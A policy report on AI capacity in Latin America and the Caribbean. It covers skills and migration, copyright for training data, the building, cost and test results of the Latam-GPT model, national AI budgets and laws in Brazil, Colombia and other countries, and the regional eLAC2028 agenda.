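A country needs only one programme to be included in these counts, so they do not show how many people graduate. In 2025 the eight countries with doctorates had a total of 29 programmes. A doctorate usually takes four or five years, so one that opened in 2025 will produce its first graduates around 2030. The school figures show what is in the curriculum, but not whether teachers know the subject or pupils have equipment to practise on. In 2025 an average of only 38.7% of the region's households had a computer.

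ILIA 2026 found that specialised skills remain scarce in the labour market, and this delay is probably part of the reason. Short courses teach skills faster. Colombia's government arranged free access to 3,800 Coursera courses in 2020, and Colombians now lead the region in learning about AI on their own. A few weeks of online study can teach an accountant to use AI well, but not to train a model.

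Women make up 24.8% of the region's AI researchers, although their scientific output is above average. Perhaps only women with unusually strong records stay in a mostly male field, but these two figures are not enough to confirm that. If as many women as men did this work, the region would have about 50% more researchers, a larger gain than most governments could expect from new doctoral programmes in the next few years.

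ECLAC's proposed regional framework for digital skills, DigCompALC, would do more for office workers and pupils than for the supply of AI engineers. It is named after DigComp, the European Union's framework, which describes what people should be able to do with digital technology, from judging information to protecting their data. A shared framework could help an employer in Uruguay understand a certificate from Peru.

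### Specialists who move abroad

Training a specialist helps a country less if she then leaves. No government keeps a register of AI specialists who emigrate, so researchers usually rely on LinkedIn, the professional networking site. Four of its employees appear in the acknowledgements of the 2025 index that ECLAC published. LinkedIn identifies members with AI skills or AI jobs from their profiles and counts how many change their location from one country to another:

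net migration = 10,000 × (arrivals − departures) / members with AI skills

If a country has 20,000 such members, and 200 arrive in a year while 300 leave, its net migration is −50 per 10,000, or a loss of 0.5% of its specialists.

Argentina went from a net loss of professionals with AI skills in 2022 to a neutral balance in 2025, according to Canal-AR. It also has the region's highest share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills, which may have given some specialists a reason to stay. Weaker hiring abroad or changes in Argentina's economy could also explain the shift.

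A country can also lose expertise when its migration balance is neutral, for example if ten experienced researchers leave and ten recent graduates arrive. An engineer in Córdoba who works remotely for a Californian company does not count as a departure, although the company gets her work. This is a smaller loss than emigration, because she pays rent and perhaps taxes in Argentina and could later start a firm there. LinkedIn data also miss people who have no profile and moves by people who do not update theirs.

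Argentina's improvement does not seem typical of the region. In its 2025 volume, ECLAC said that the region had fallen further behind the world average in AI talent since 2022 and was losing talent faster. Low spending on research is a likely cause, because people with doctorates need laboratories and posts. Brazil spends the most in the region on research and development of all kinds, at 1.19% of GDP.

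### Data and copyright

Skilled people who stay in the region also need data. Governments, companies and universities there produce plenty of it, but developers often cannot get it. In the 2025 index, 15 of 19 countries scored below 50 out of 100 for data availability. Chile scored highest with 66, followed by Mexico with 56.33. *Enabling Factors* described availability as stagnant, even though the overall data score rose.

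Data quality is a further problem. A court may publish all its rulings, but only as scanned pages, and converting them into text introduces errors. Two health ministries may record the same disease under different codes. People who know the subject have to fix these problems before training, and the work is slow.

Copyright is a separate obstacle because training a language model requires copying text, which normally requires the owner's permission unless the law makes an exception. Most lawyers treat training as a form of text and data mining, the use of computers to find patterns in large collections of text or figures, although some authors' groups disagree.

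The EU has had a copyright exception for text and data mining since 2019. Research organisations may mine works they can lawfully access, and others may do so unless the owner has objected. Singapore adopted a broad exception in 2021, so all five of ILIA's comparison countries have one. Most Latin American countries do not. According to TeleSemana, the 2026 index report says that this limits local model training and makes independent development more expensive, and it proposes rules that meet the needs of research.

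Without a copyright exception, a developer has to find each owner and negotiate an agreement, which costs nearly as much for a small archive as for a large one. If each agreement cost $5,000 in staff and legal time, 75 of them would cost $375,000, about as much as the computing for Latam-GPT's main training stage. Even if all of Latam-GPT's text had come from 75 partners, each would have supplied about 4 billion tokens on average. At that rate, a developer would need nearly 3,800 partners to match the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train the model that Latam-GPT started from.

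The lack of an exception also puts local developers at a disadvantage. A company that trains its model in a country with looser rules can copy Latin American websites there and sell the model in Latin America.

An exception would also have drawbacks. A textbook publisher in Lima could lose the chance to sell a licence, and foreign companies could use the exception as easily as local ones. Limiting the exception to research would protect publishers better, but it might then not cover a model like Latam-GPT, which companies may use commercially. An exception also wouldn't open archives that are not online. Those would still require agreements, which is where a regional project has the most to add.

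### How CENIA built Latam-GPT

Latam-GPT is the region's most concrete attempt to take ownership of AI. It is a model for developers to build on rather than a chatbot for the public. CENIA presented it in Santiago on 10 February 2026 with Gabriel Boric, then Chile's president, and in early June released its parameters for anyone to download.

The reported number of partners varies by source and date. *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* (Rivero, 2026) gives 33 institutional alliances and 15 countries, while the Chilean broadcaster TVR reported 65 formal alliances. The developers' description of the model, copied on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, cites more than 75 institutions.

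CENIA built Latam-GPT by adapting Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024. The team first trained Llama further on material chosen for the region, a stage called continued pre-training. It then used supervised fine-tuning, training the model on examples of instructions and good responses so that it would answer questions and hold a conversation.

The first stage is needed because words and names from Latin America are rare in the text that companies collect from the web. Florez (2026), head of the pre-training team, explains in the presentation *Latam GPT* that rare words have little influence on a model's parameters during training. Developers therefore have to increase their share deliberately. The project's promoters say that Spanish makes up about 4% of the training data of large models and Portuguese about 2%.

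The team collected material from universities, national libraries and congresses. Much of it had never been in a web collection. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* lists court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia. Gabriela Arriagada, who leads the project's ethics team, told WINK News that private sources had supplied data through alliances and that the project used synthetic data (text written by AI) for underrepresented areas.

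Launch reports put the collection at more than eight terabytes, but the developers trained on about 297 billion tokens, or about 1.3 terabytes of plain text. Most of the collection was therefore probably duplicates, images of pages or text that the team rejected. The training text covers 20 countries and includes English as well as Spanish and Portuguese. It is unclear how much of it comes from the region. At the release, the developers promised to soon publish the data, a catalogue of it and a technical report.

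### Computing and cost

Florez estimates the calculations for the first stage with the usual rule for training:

6 × 70 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 1.26 × 10²³

He says 128 of Nvidia's H200 chips could do this in six days. That would require each chip to perform about 1,900 trillion calculations a second, roughly twice what an H200 can do at the precision developers normally use for training. At a more realistic 400 trillion, the work would take about four weeks. His cost estimate of $360,000 fits the longer time, because it comes to about $4 an hour per chip, close to a normal rental price.

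Rivero reported that CENIA provided about $300,000 of the project's initial funding and the development bank CAF another $250,000. This is very little for a language model of this size, and it was enough only because Meta had already paid for most of the training. Repeating Meta's training on 15 trillion tokens would take 50 times as many calculations as the regional stage and cost about $18 million at the same price per calculation. Florez gives a lower figure, $1.2 million, for training a model from scratch, but on only 2 trillion tokens, which would probably have produced a much weaker model.

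The team trained the first version on Amazon's cloud, according to Particle.news' *Chile Launches Latam-GPT, Open-Source AI Model Built for Latin America*, and planned further training on a new supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile. The model now runs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In October 2026, Microsoft agreed to contribute technical help and $250,000 in Azure credits until February 2027, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026). The credits are worth almost half the initial budget, but CENIA can spend them only with Microsoft.

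### What general models know about the region

A regional model is useful only if general models know too little about the region. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (Karmim, Pino and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 23,000 multiple-choice questions on 20 Latin American countries and a similar set on Spain. The questions come from Wikipedia articles on subjects such as food, dialect, religious celebrations and local institutions.

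Every model did better on questions about Spain than on those about Spanish-speaking Latin America. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, answered 88.0% of the questions on Spain correctly and 81.5% of those on Latin America. The gap was smaller for Mistral-large, which had the highest score on Latin America, at 87.6% for Spain and 85.4% for Latin America. The two sets contain different questions, so some of the gap may reflect differences in difficulty. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) reports a similar pattern for vocabulary. GPT-4o scored 0.80 for Spain, 0.74 for Mexico and 0.61 for Puerto Rico.

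Karmim and colleagues also tested PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish. They wrote that it did not outperform medium-sized general models, but their results show it slightly ahead of GPT-4.1-mini, with 82.0% on Latin America, and behind Mistral-medium, with 83.9%. They did not yet have results for Latam-GPT.

A model has to search the web for information about recent events. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) compared three search engines with four AI assistants on about 1,900 events in nine countries and found that the assistants drew on news that was less local and less varied than the search engines' results. A regional model would not fix this by itself, since the result depends largely on which pages the search system finds.

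### Latam-GPT's test results

CENIA released the model without test scores. Vladimir Araujo, a researcher who has studied how models forget, ran his own tests and published them in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*. He compared LatamGPT with Meta's own conversational version of Llama 3.1 70B and with two newer, smaller models, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B. Araujo has a connection to the project, having written a paper with CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto, but LatamGPT did not do well in his tests.

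| Test, in Spanish | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO (regional culture, 104,847 questions) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque (regional culture, 500 questions) | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX (academic subjects) | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| EQ-Bench (understanding emotions) | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
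| HeadQA (medical examinations) | 51.2 | 50.4 | – | 52.0 |

The table leaves out Gemma's HeadQA score, which Araujo attributes to a fault in the test run. He ran nearly every test only once and turned off the newer models' ability to reason at length before answering. Leaving it on would probably have raised their scores in mathematics and academic subjects.

The CHOCLO result shows a real gain in regional knowledge. The test has so many questions that a lead of 1.9 points over Llama is far too large to be chance, and the lead appears on easy, intermediate and difficult questions. Trueque has only 500 questions, so the lead of 2.6 points there could easily be chance, but Gemma's lead of 12.8 points on the same test is too large to be explained that way.

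Araujo's results suggest that a model's size matters a good deal for regional knowledge, although he concludes that this knowledge does not come from size or recency, because the newer models did worse on CHOCLO. Llama was already 6.3 points ahead of Gemma without CENIA's regional training, which added only 1.9 points. Llama has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma, and larger models generally retain more little-known facts.

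The two cultural tests also draw on different sources, which may explain why they disagree. Florez says that the Latam-GPT team created CHOCLO from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and Trueque from questions that Latin Americans asked in a live chat over six months. CHOCLO is therefore closer to an encyclopaedia, while Trueque is probably closer to what people want to know. Tests by others would be better evidence, because CENIA's team made both of these tests and the training data.

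Latam-GPT lost much more in general ability than it gained in regional knowledge. It scored almost 16 points below Llama on academic subjects and 10 points below in mathematics. The likely cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a model on new material changes parameters that its earlier abilities depended on. Araujo could not confirm this because CENIA has not released the version from before the second stage of training.

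The developers knew about the risk. Florez reports that scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 73% to 63% during the team's experiments. He describes two remedies: changing the parameters in smaller steps, and mixing in scientific and technical material so that the model continues to train on it. Araujo's results suggest that these remedies did not fully work, or that the second stage did further damage.

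A ministry choosing a model today would usually do better with a newer general one, even for many questions about the region. Latam-GPT might still suit work that depends on obscure cultural facts, if the ministry tests it first. For such work, the ministry could also give a general model reliable documents to search, which would be easier to update.

### Who uses it

By late July 2026, nearly two months after the release, LatamGPT's Hugging Face page showed 891 downloads. The site normally counts only the previous 30 days, and downloads are a poor measure of use because a single one could serve a whole university or be a failed experiment. Even so, the number is small for a model meant for a region of more than 600 million people. One user had reported a fault that made the model repeat the same word endlessly.

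Hardware is one obstacle to using Latam-GPT. Its parameters alone take up 140 gigabytes of memory, so it needs at least two large GPUs. Renting two at $3 an hour each would cost about $4,400 a month if they ran all the time. Developers can compress the model or pay to use it through a hosting company such as Featherless AI, but they can do the same with stronger models.

CENIA and Microsoft plan case studies in education, health and public services. TeleSemana noted in October that their agreement had not yet produced a finished application for companies or the public. If a school system or hospital adopts one of these projects and keeps paying for it, that would be much better evidence of use than downloads.

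### The criticism and the developers' replies

Rivero doubts that Latam-GPT can keep any advantage, because large companies could adapt their own models to the region at little cost. He also questions whether governments will keep supporting it, citing the fibre-optic network that the South American bloc UNASUR announced in 2009 and never built.

Soto answers the first criticism by saying that the companies may not bother. "We cannot sit around waiting for them", he said in an interview with *Wired* that Rivero quotes. He thinks a foreign model would probably talk about George Washington if asked for an example to use in a Latin American school. That complaint is weaker now that general models correctly answer more than 80% of questions on the region's culture. But his argument that companies may not prioritise the region still holds, especially for languages with few paying speakers, such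 as Quechua and Guaraní. Latam-GPT does not serve those speakers well yet either, because its developers optimised it only for Spanish, Portuguese and English.

CENIA also rejects the comparison with leading companies. In an interview with Bove (2026), in *Inteligencia artificial*, its executive director, Rodrigo Durán, explained why he was not trying to compete with other initiatives. Soto compares the project to a hospital scanner, without which researchers cannot study magnetic resonance imaging. This is the developers' best reply, because people who have collected the data, run training on more than a hundred GPUs and seen a model forget what it had learned know things they could not learn by renting a model. The OECD's entry on *Latam‑GPT* (2026) also lists regional datasets, tests, infrastructure and expertise among the project's aims, alongside the model. But researchers could gain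 some of this experience by adapting much smaller models, at a fraction of the cost.

### A regional model on a foreign base

LatamGPT's *LATAM GPT*, the project's page, says that Latam-GPT is "built entirely in the region". That can apply only to the work that CENIA and its partners did, because Meta did about 98% of the model's pre-training, measured in tokens.

The model is also not open source in the usual sense, although *Chile launches open source AI model Latam-GPT* (Linna, 2026), published on a European Commission website, describes it that way. Its users have to accept Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, which forbids certain uses, requires developers to display "Built with Llama", and makes companies with more than 700 million monthly users ask Meta for permission. Few organisations in the region would notice these limits, but they still subject a model meant to strengthen Latin America's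 technological sovereignty to conditions written by an American company.

Spain instead developed its own public model, ALIA-40b, which has 40 billion parameters. Its developers trained it from scratch on 9.37 trillion tokens and released it under Apache 2.0, a licence with very few conditions, according to Hugging Face's *ALIA 40b*. By the usual rule, this training took about 18 times as many calculations as Latam-GPT's regional stage. Training from scratch gives Spain a stronger claim to have made its own model, but it took much more computing and does not guarantee a better result.

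Whether Latam-GPT counts as ownership depends on what ownership means. CENIA and its partners have made the technology more their own by choosing the training material and learning how to train a model on it. They also have some control over the model, as they would over any open-weight model. There is little sign so far that it helps the region keep more of AI's economic value. Florez argues that "whoever owns the models captures the productivity surplus", but a free model with few users earns almost nothing for its owner.

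The data may prove more valuable than the model. In a companion article, *Local Knowledge at a Price*, Araujo points out that a model adapted from Llama inherits Llama's limits, while a good regional collection can improve any model, including future ones. Other developers can benefit only if CENIA publishes the collection, which some agreements with its partners may not allow. CENIA could also train a newer base model on the data. At Florez's prices, repeating the first stage with a model the size of Gemma 4 31B would cost about $160,000, less than Microsoft's credits are worth.

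## National strategies, budgets and laws

Projects like Latam-GPT need continued funding, but most governments in the region have an AI strategy without an explicit budget. ILIA 2026 found that 17 of the 20 countries (85%) have a national strategy in force or in development, and 15 (75%) have an institution formally in charge of AI. Only Brazil and Colombia have explicitly allocated budgets within their national frameworks, according to the Jamaica Gleaner.

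### From a document to a result

If a government promises in its strategy to use AI to shorten the wait for X-ray results, for example, one body has to be responsible for this, with enough authority to settle disputes between the health ministry and the digital agency. That body needs a budget that covers running costs as well as the purchase, and staff who can write the contract and test the system. The government also needs to set a deadline, so that parliament knows when to ask what has happened, and publish the results, so that patients and journalists can check whether the wait got shorter.

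These elements depend on one another. A responsible body can do little without money, and a ministry with money but no specialists will probably buy what the first supplier offers.

Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU, found that the objectives of the country's first AI strategy, from 2021, were not specific, measurable, realistic or time-bound. As a result, nobody could determine whether the science ministry had met them or hold it accountable.

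Cybersecurity shows the same gap between rules and the capacity to apply them. In the 2025 index, 18 of 19 countries scored above 60 out of 100 on cybersecurity, and several had passed laws on cybercrime and the protection of critical infrastructure. Yet CENIA found most of them lacked qualified specialists and institutions that could handle attacks. It also warned of "symbolic compliance" with international commitments that governments do not build into domestic policies.

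### What the percentages include

The category "in force or in development" covers both plans with money and staff and drafts that ministries may never finish. At least two of the 17 countries with a strategy have no institution formally in charge, and 15 have no explicit budget. The 85% figure is therefore best read as the share of governments that have taken up the subject.

"Explicitly allocated" is a much stricter test, but it leaves out money that governments spend on AI under other headings, such as university grants, a digital agency's payroll or a tax office's software budget. It also doesn't show how large an allocation is, whether it is a loan or a grant, or how much the government has paid out. TeleSemana noted that even the Brazilian and Colombian sums are far below those of leading countries.

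### Brazil's plan

Brazil's government presented its national AI plan for 2024 to 2028 in July 2024, with a total budget of R$23.03 billion, or about $4.6 billion at five reais to the dollar. The plan allocates R$13.79 billion to business innovation and R$103.25 million to support for regulation and governance, according to *Plano IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024). Most of the rest is for infrastructure and development, public services and training.

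The total is less impressive once it is divided by source, as the presentation *Plano Brasileiro de IA* does.

| Source of the money | R$ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Credit, mainly from public lenders | 12.72 | 55% |
| Grants from the national science fund (FNDCT) | 5.57 | 24% |
| Ordinary federal budget | 2.90 | 13% |
| Private sector | 1.06 | 5% |
| State-owned companies | 0.43 | 2% |
| Other | 0.36 | 2% |

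More than half of the plan is credit, which firms have to repay. If a public bank lends a factory R$10 million at five percentage points below the market rate, the first-year subsidy is R$500,000, not the full R$10 million. The bank can lend only to firms that apply. The grants and the ordinary budget total R$8.47 billion, or about R$1.7 billion a year, and the government has to confirm the budget part every year.

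Little of this seems to be new money. The science fund existed long before the plan, and its grants for AI would take up about 15% of the R$7.3 billion it used in 2025. Unless the fund grows, they would leave less for other research. The plan's largest item, at R$9.1 billion, is AI for the goals of Nova Indústria Brasil, an industrial policy the government had launched six months earlier. The plan assigns no science-fund grants to this item, so most of it is probably lending, and some of those loans might have gone to the same firms without an AI plan.

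Small firms get much less. The plan sets aside R$305 million for AI in micro-enterprises and small firms, and R$28 million to raise the productivity of smaller industrial firms. Together these make up about 1.4% of the total, although small firms are the furthest behind in using AI. They can also apply for some of the credit, but those that have never had a bank loan are unlikely to take one out for software.

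It is unclear how much Brazil has spent so far. The money passes through several lenders, funds and ministries, so even insiders have difficulty adding it up. A working group of 15 ministries and agencies must report every year on how the plan is being carried out, according to the science ministry's slides, also called *Plano IA para o Bem de Todos*. The science committee of Brazil's Senado Federal has also evaluated the plan and the earlier strategy.

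Official reports can also make spending look further along than it is, because "executed" can mean either formally committed or paid out. In late 2025 the government added R$16 billion to the science fund's lending, for technology of all kinds. By the end of the year it had formally committed the whole sum but paid out only R$1.8 billion.

Brazil's government took its most concrete step in August 2026, two years into the plan, when it announced R$2.3 billion for supercomputing. About R$1 billion would buy a machine for the state of Rio Grande do Norte, and R$1.3 billion would pay for facilities in Rio de Janeiro in partnership with the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek, according to Inversor Latam's *Brasil anunció una inversión de 2.300 millones de reales en IA* (2026). The government said it would use the infrastructure mainly to develop large language models, according to a Reuters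 report in La República, *Brasil crea iniciativa de supercomputadoras con IA* (2026).

The R$1 billion would substantially expand what Brazil can do. If all of it went on GPUs at $50,000 each, including servers, it would buy about 4,000. They could train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens in six or seven weeks, while 140 GPUs would take three and a half years. Many countries could not match that capacity even if they pooled their budgets.

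Brasil de Fato's *Governo Lula lança plano brasileiro para inteligência artificial* (2026) described technological sovereignty as the focus of the August measures. The machines will still depend on foreign suppliers, but dividing the projects between China and the United States gives Brazil some protection if either restricts exports. The announcement came less than seven weeks before a presidential election, which is a good reason to wait for signed contracts and delivered machines before counting the capacity.

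### Colombia's policy

Colombia's National Council for Economic and Social Policy (CONPES) approved a national AI policy, CONPES 4144, in February 2025. The policy runs to 2030 and is estimated to cost 479 billion pesos, or roughly $120 million. Its 106 actions cover ethics and governance, data and infrastructure, research, skills, risk reduction, and the use of AI by firms and public bodies.

If the money were divided equally, each action would get a little over $1 million, or less than $200,000 a year. That is enough for a training course or a set of guidelines, but not for a national computing centre. Colombia plans to spend a little over $2 per inhabitant over about six years. Brazil plans to spend about $8 per inhabitant over five years, even excluding the loans and private money.

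CONPES documents are useful because they assign each action to an agency, with dates and an estimated cost, and the national planning department tracks progress. But a CONPES document is not a budget law, so the agencies normally have to find the money within their own spending limits. The 479 billion pesos are mostly what the agencies intend to spend, not extra money from the finance ministry. An agency that has to make cuts can postpone its AI actions without asking Congress. As in Brazil, the amount paid so far is unclear.

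Semana's *Colombia tiene documentos sobre IA, lo que no tiene es una política* (2026), an opinion column published less than three weeks after a new president took office, argued that Colombia has documents about AI but no policy. The columnist also argued that a country gains clarity by opening its technology decisions to scrutiny, not by repeating slogans about innovation. The claim that Colombia has no policy goes too far, since it has a document with dates, costs and responsible agencies, which is more than most countries in the region have. The call for scrutiny is fair, because the policy will matter only if someone checks what the agencies do with it.

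*Qué debe aprender Colombia de Brasil en materia de soberanía tecnológica* (Arias Rivera, 2026) presents Brazil as a country Colombia should learn from. Colombia could copy Brazil's dedicated science fund, which gives researchers more reliable money than annual requests to each ministry. Copying the supercomputers would make less sense, because the R$2.3 billion that Brazil announced for them is almost four times the cost of Colombia's entire policy.

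### Chile and Panama

Chile has ranked first in every edition of the index, but in 2026 it was not among the countries with an explicit AI budget. It does spend public money on AI. Its research agency helps fund CENIA, the development agency Corfo offered $7 million for a supercomputing facility, and universities share a national computing laboratory. Chile has had a national policy since 2021, which its science ministry, MinCiencia, called a relevant strategic precedent for the government that took office in March 2022.

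The difference between Brazil and Chile is therefore smaller than the budget indicator suggests. Brazil meets the indicator with a plan made up largely of loans, while Chile does not meet it even though it funds institutions that have existed for years. The weakness of Chile's approach is that the money is spread across several budgets, so the total is hard to see and a new government can cut one piece at a time without announcing that it has abandoned the policy.

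Panama lags more in governance than in infrastructure. Its governance score is 11.4 points below the regional average, and Newsroom Panama reported that the country is especially weak in carrying out policy and coordinating institutions. Its score for research, development and adoption is 6.1 points below average. Under the 2025 edition's weights, which give governance a quarter of the total, these two gaps account for about 5 of the 5.2 points between Panama's overall score and the regional average. Its enabling factors, such as connectivity and hardware, must therefore be close to average.

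If Panama reached the regional average in governance, its total score would rise from 39.3 to about 42.2, but it would still rank 11th, behind the Dominican Republic. The practical benefits could be larger than the effect on its rank. Panama already has fast broadband, many data centres for its size and a good framework for protecting personal data, so a small team with the authority to coordinate ministries might achieve more than another investment in cables.

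### What a small state can do alone

Trinidad and Tobago, with about 1.4 million people, created a Ministry of Public Administration and Artificial Intelligence in 2025. This gives its body responsible for AI more political weight than those of many larger neighbours, though including AI in a ministry's name does not in itself provide staff or money. The country passed a data protection law in 2011, but successive governments left much of it out of force for more than a decade.

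At Colombia's rate of spending per inhabitant, Trinidad and Tobago would have about $3 million for six years. This would pay for around ten specialists at $50,000 a year, and nothing else. Ten capable people could still do a lot in a government of that size. They could write standard contract terms for buying AI, test products before ministries sign, train civil servants, and publish a list of the systems the state uses. They could also adapt British or Canadian guidelines without translating them, an advantage over Spanish-speaking countries.

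Ten people could not run a national computing centre or supervise every company that sells AI in the country. The government would also have little power over a large supplier, which could refuse its conditions and lose almost no revenue. A small state can influence local resellers through its own purchases, but it needs allies to influence the companies that make the models.

### Where the laws stand

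A government can also direct AI by law, which costs much less than building computers. Peru and El Salvador have binding laws specifically for AI, while Brazil and Chile have spent years considering bills.

| Country | Stage | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Peru | Law since July 2023; detailed rules in force since January 2026 | Promotes AI, prohibits some uses and sets duties for high-risk ones, with staggered deadlines |
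| El Salvador | Law since early 2025 | Promotes AI, creates a national agency and gives developers some protection from liability |
| Brazil | The Senate passed a bill in December 2024; the Chamber of Deputies was still considering it in October 2026 | Would prohibit some uses, regulate high-risk ones and give people rights over automated decisions |
| Chile | The Chamber of Deputies passed a bill in October 2025 and sent it to the Senate | Would regulate AI according to risk |

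Having an AI law is a poor indicator of how strictly a country regulates AI. El Salvador's law is mainly meant to attract investors. Peru's was originally a short statement in favour of AI, and the government added most of the obligations two years later.

Brazil's Bill 2338 of 2023 matters most because of the size of the country's market. It would give people affected by a high-risk AI system the right to have a decision explained and to challenge it. Companies would have to assess how these systems affect rights, and could face fines of up to R$50 million or 2% of revenue for each violation.

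The Senate approved the bill unanimously on 10 December 2024, but the Chamber has repeatedly postponed its vote. Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, had agreed with the deputy in charge of the text to vote on 27 May 2026, according to *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), a summary by the law firm TozziniFreire. The vote did not take place that day. In June, Motta said progress depended on talks with the Senate, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). By July, Congress had postponed the matter until after the October elections. On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

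Motta had a practical reason to seek agreement first. If the Chamber changes the bill significantly, the Senate must vote on it again, according to Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act*. There was also a constitutional problem, because only the executive may propose new administrative structures. In December 2025 the government therefore sent Congress a second bill to create the system of regulators, with the data protection authority (ANPD) as coordinator, and Congress has to combine the two. In a statement from the Câmara dos Deputados, Motta celebrated the Chamber's approval of a separate bill on digital markets, but that bill concerns competition and does not settle these issues.

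Brazilian companies still have rules to follow. Since August 2026, the medical council has held doctors responsible for the final decision when AI is used in a diagnosis, and has barred AI systems from giving a diagnosis directly to a patient. The telecommunications regulator requires operators to follow eight principles, including non-discrimination and transparency. General laws on consumers and personal data also apply. Someone whose job application is rejected by a program has no AI-specific rules to rely on, only laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

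### Rights and the cost to developers

Supporters of strict rules argue that the people most affected by AI have the least influence over it. A loan applicant, for example, does not choose the bank's software and may never learn that it made a mistake. If several banks use the same software, one error can keep her from getting credit at all. A right to an explanation and human review would give her a way to correct the error, and an assessment of the software before the bank starts using it might prevent the error.

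They also fear that lobbying has already weakened Brazil's bill. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, by the research and advocacy organisation Data Privacy Brasil, reports that in November 2024 the senator in charge of the text removed protections for workers, including provisions on mass layoffs and on workers' part in assessing effects on rights. He did so in response to requests from the national confederation of industry. Data Privacy Brasil publicly objected to the weakening of the bill.

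Opponents reply that rules written for large companies burden small local ones most. If an impact assessment costs $40,000, that is 8% of annual revenue for a start-up in Recife that earns $500,000, but less than 0.01% for a company that earns $500 million. A multinational may also have already done similar work to comply with European law. The start-up might then drop its own product and resell a foreign one, the opposite of what ECLAC wants.

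An article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) argued that the bill, which promises predictability, could produce the opposite if the Chamber leaves it unchanged. The TCU listed nine risks of regulating AI, including less capacity to innovate and obstacles to better digital public services. The auditors described these as possible effects but did not measure them, and they made no specific recommendations. Their point about public services still matters, because waiting two years for permission to use a good system may also harm a hospital's patients.

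Each argument is right about some cases. A tool that suggests captions for a shop's photographs hardly needs an assessment, but one that ranks job applicants does, however small its developer is. A law that limits the heavy duties to systems like the one ranking applicants would protect most of the people at risk and leave most start-ups alone. The cost argument is also weaker for the worker protections that the Senate removed, because they would have applied largely to employers that use AI. The industrial lobby asked for their removal, and its interests differ from those of a small software company.

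Copyright has proved harder to settle because any payment that local newspapers receive for training data is a cost to the local developers who need it. At a debate in August 2026, specialists and government representatives wanted the law to protect journalism and authors without holding back innovation, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026).

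Delay also hurts the companies that oppose the bill. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) described firms that face a legal vacuum but must still meet strict new demands from the electoral court. A start-up designing a medical product now has to guess which tests the law will require when the product is ready to sell, while large companies can pay lawyers to prepare for several outcomes.

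Regulators can reduce some of these costs without waiting for Congress. In March 2026 the ANPD began a "sandbox", in which companies test AI systems under its supervision, TozziniFreire reported. The three companies it chose work on the security of AI agents, railway management and medical AI. Such programmes help small developers most, since they get advice on the rules before spending money on the wrong product. But three companies are very few for a country of more than 200 million people, and a larger programme would need more of the specialists regulators already struggle to hire.

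## The regional agenda adopted in December 2026

On 2 December 2026, governments meeting in São Paulo adopted a new Digital and Artificial Intelligence Agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean (eLAC2028). It is the closest thing to an official reply to ECLAC's October call, because government delegates approved it. Its main purpose is cooperation, which matters most to small states that can afford a few specialists but not a computing centre.

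### Which costs countries can share

In October, ECLAC and CENIA said that one country may not have enough capacity in computing, research, advanced talent or standards-setting. All four have costs that don't shrink with the size of the country. A doctoral programme needs perhaps ten professors whether it admits 40 students or four. If Trinidad and Tobago has only three good candidates a year, it would do better to run a programme with its neighbours.

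ECLAC's *eLAC* (2026), a briefing note, argues that the region needs common positions because global debates on AI standards and rules are already under way. Standards are technical rules that companies and regulators in many countries follow, for example on how to test a model for errors. Committees of specialists write them over several years, and a country that sends nobody has little influence on the result. If sending two specialists to the main committees cost $200,000 a year in pay and travel, ten countries could send them jointly for $20,000 each.

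Once someone has written a standard contract for buying AI, or a test of how well models understand Caribbean English, every country can copy it at almost no cost. GPU time is much harder to share because two countries cannot use the same hour. But when anyone can copy a good, each government may wait for another to pay for it. Latam-GPT, for example, got much of its initial funding from CENIA itself.

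Even if the countries in the index pooled all their investment in AI, they would have only 1.12% of the world total, a figure that ABC Color's *Avance de la IA impulsa debate sobre soberanía digital durante la Asamblea* (2026) cited as background to a debate during the UN General Assembly in September. Cooperation could get a researcher in Honduras time on a good computer, but it would not make the region a rival to the United States or China in AI.

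### How eLAC works

The process began in July 2000, when countries convened by Brazil and ECLAC approved a declaration in Florianópolis on using information technology for development. In 2005, while preparing for a UN summit on the information society, they adopted the first plan of action, eLAC2007. ECLAC's *Digital agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean* lists the plans that followed. Since 2018 the ministerial conference has met every two years, and the number in an agenda's name is the year it ends.

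The conference, the highest body, adopts each agenda and evaluates whether countries met the objectives of the last one. Between conferences, a board of presiding officers supervises the work and represents the agenda in other forums. Each government names a focal point, the institution or person that the others contact. Working groups bring together officials from several countries on one subject. In an April 2026 presentation, *La Agenda Digital Regional eLAC* (Llinás Vargas, 2026), Marco Llinás listed four groups, on AI, the digital economy, the Caribbean, and "meaningful connectivity", which means internet access good and cheap enough to be useful.

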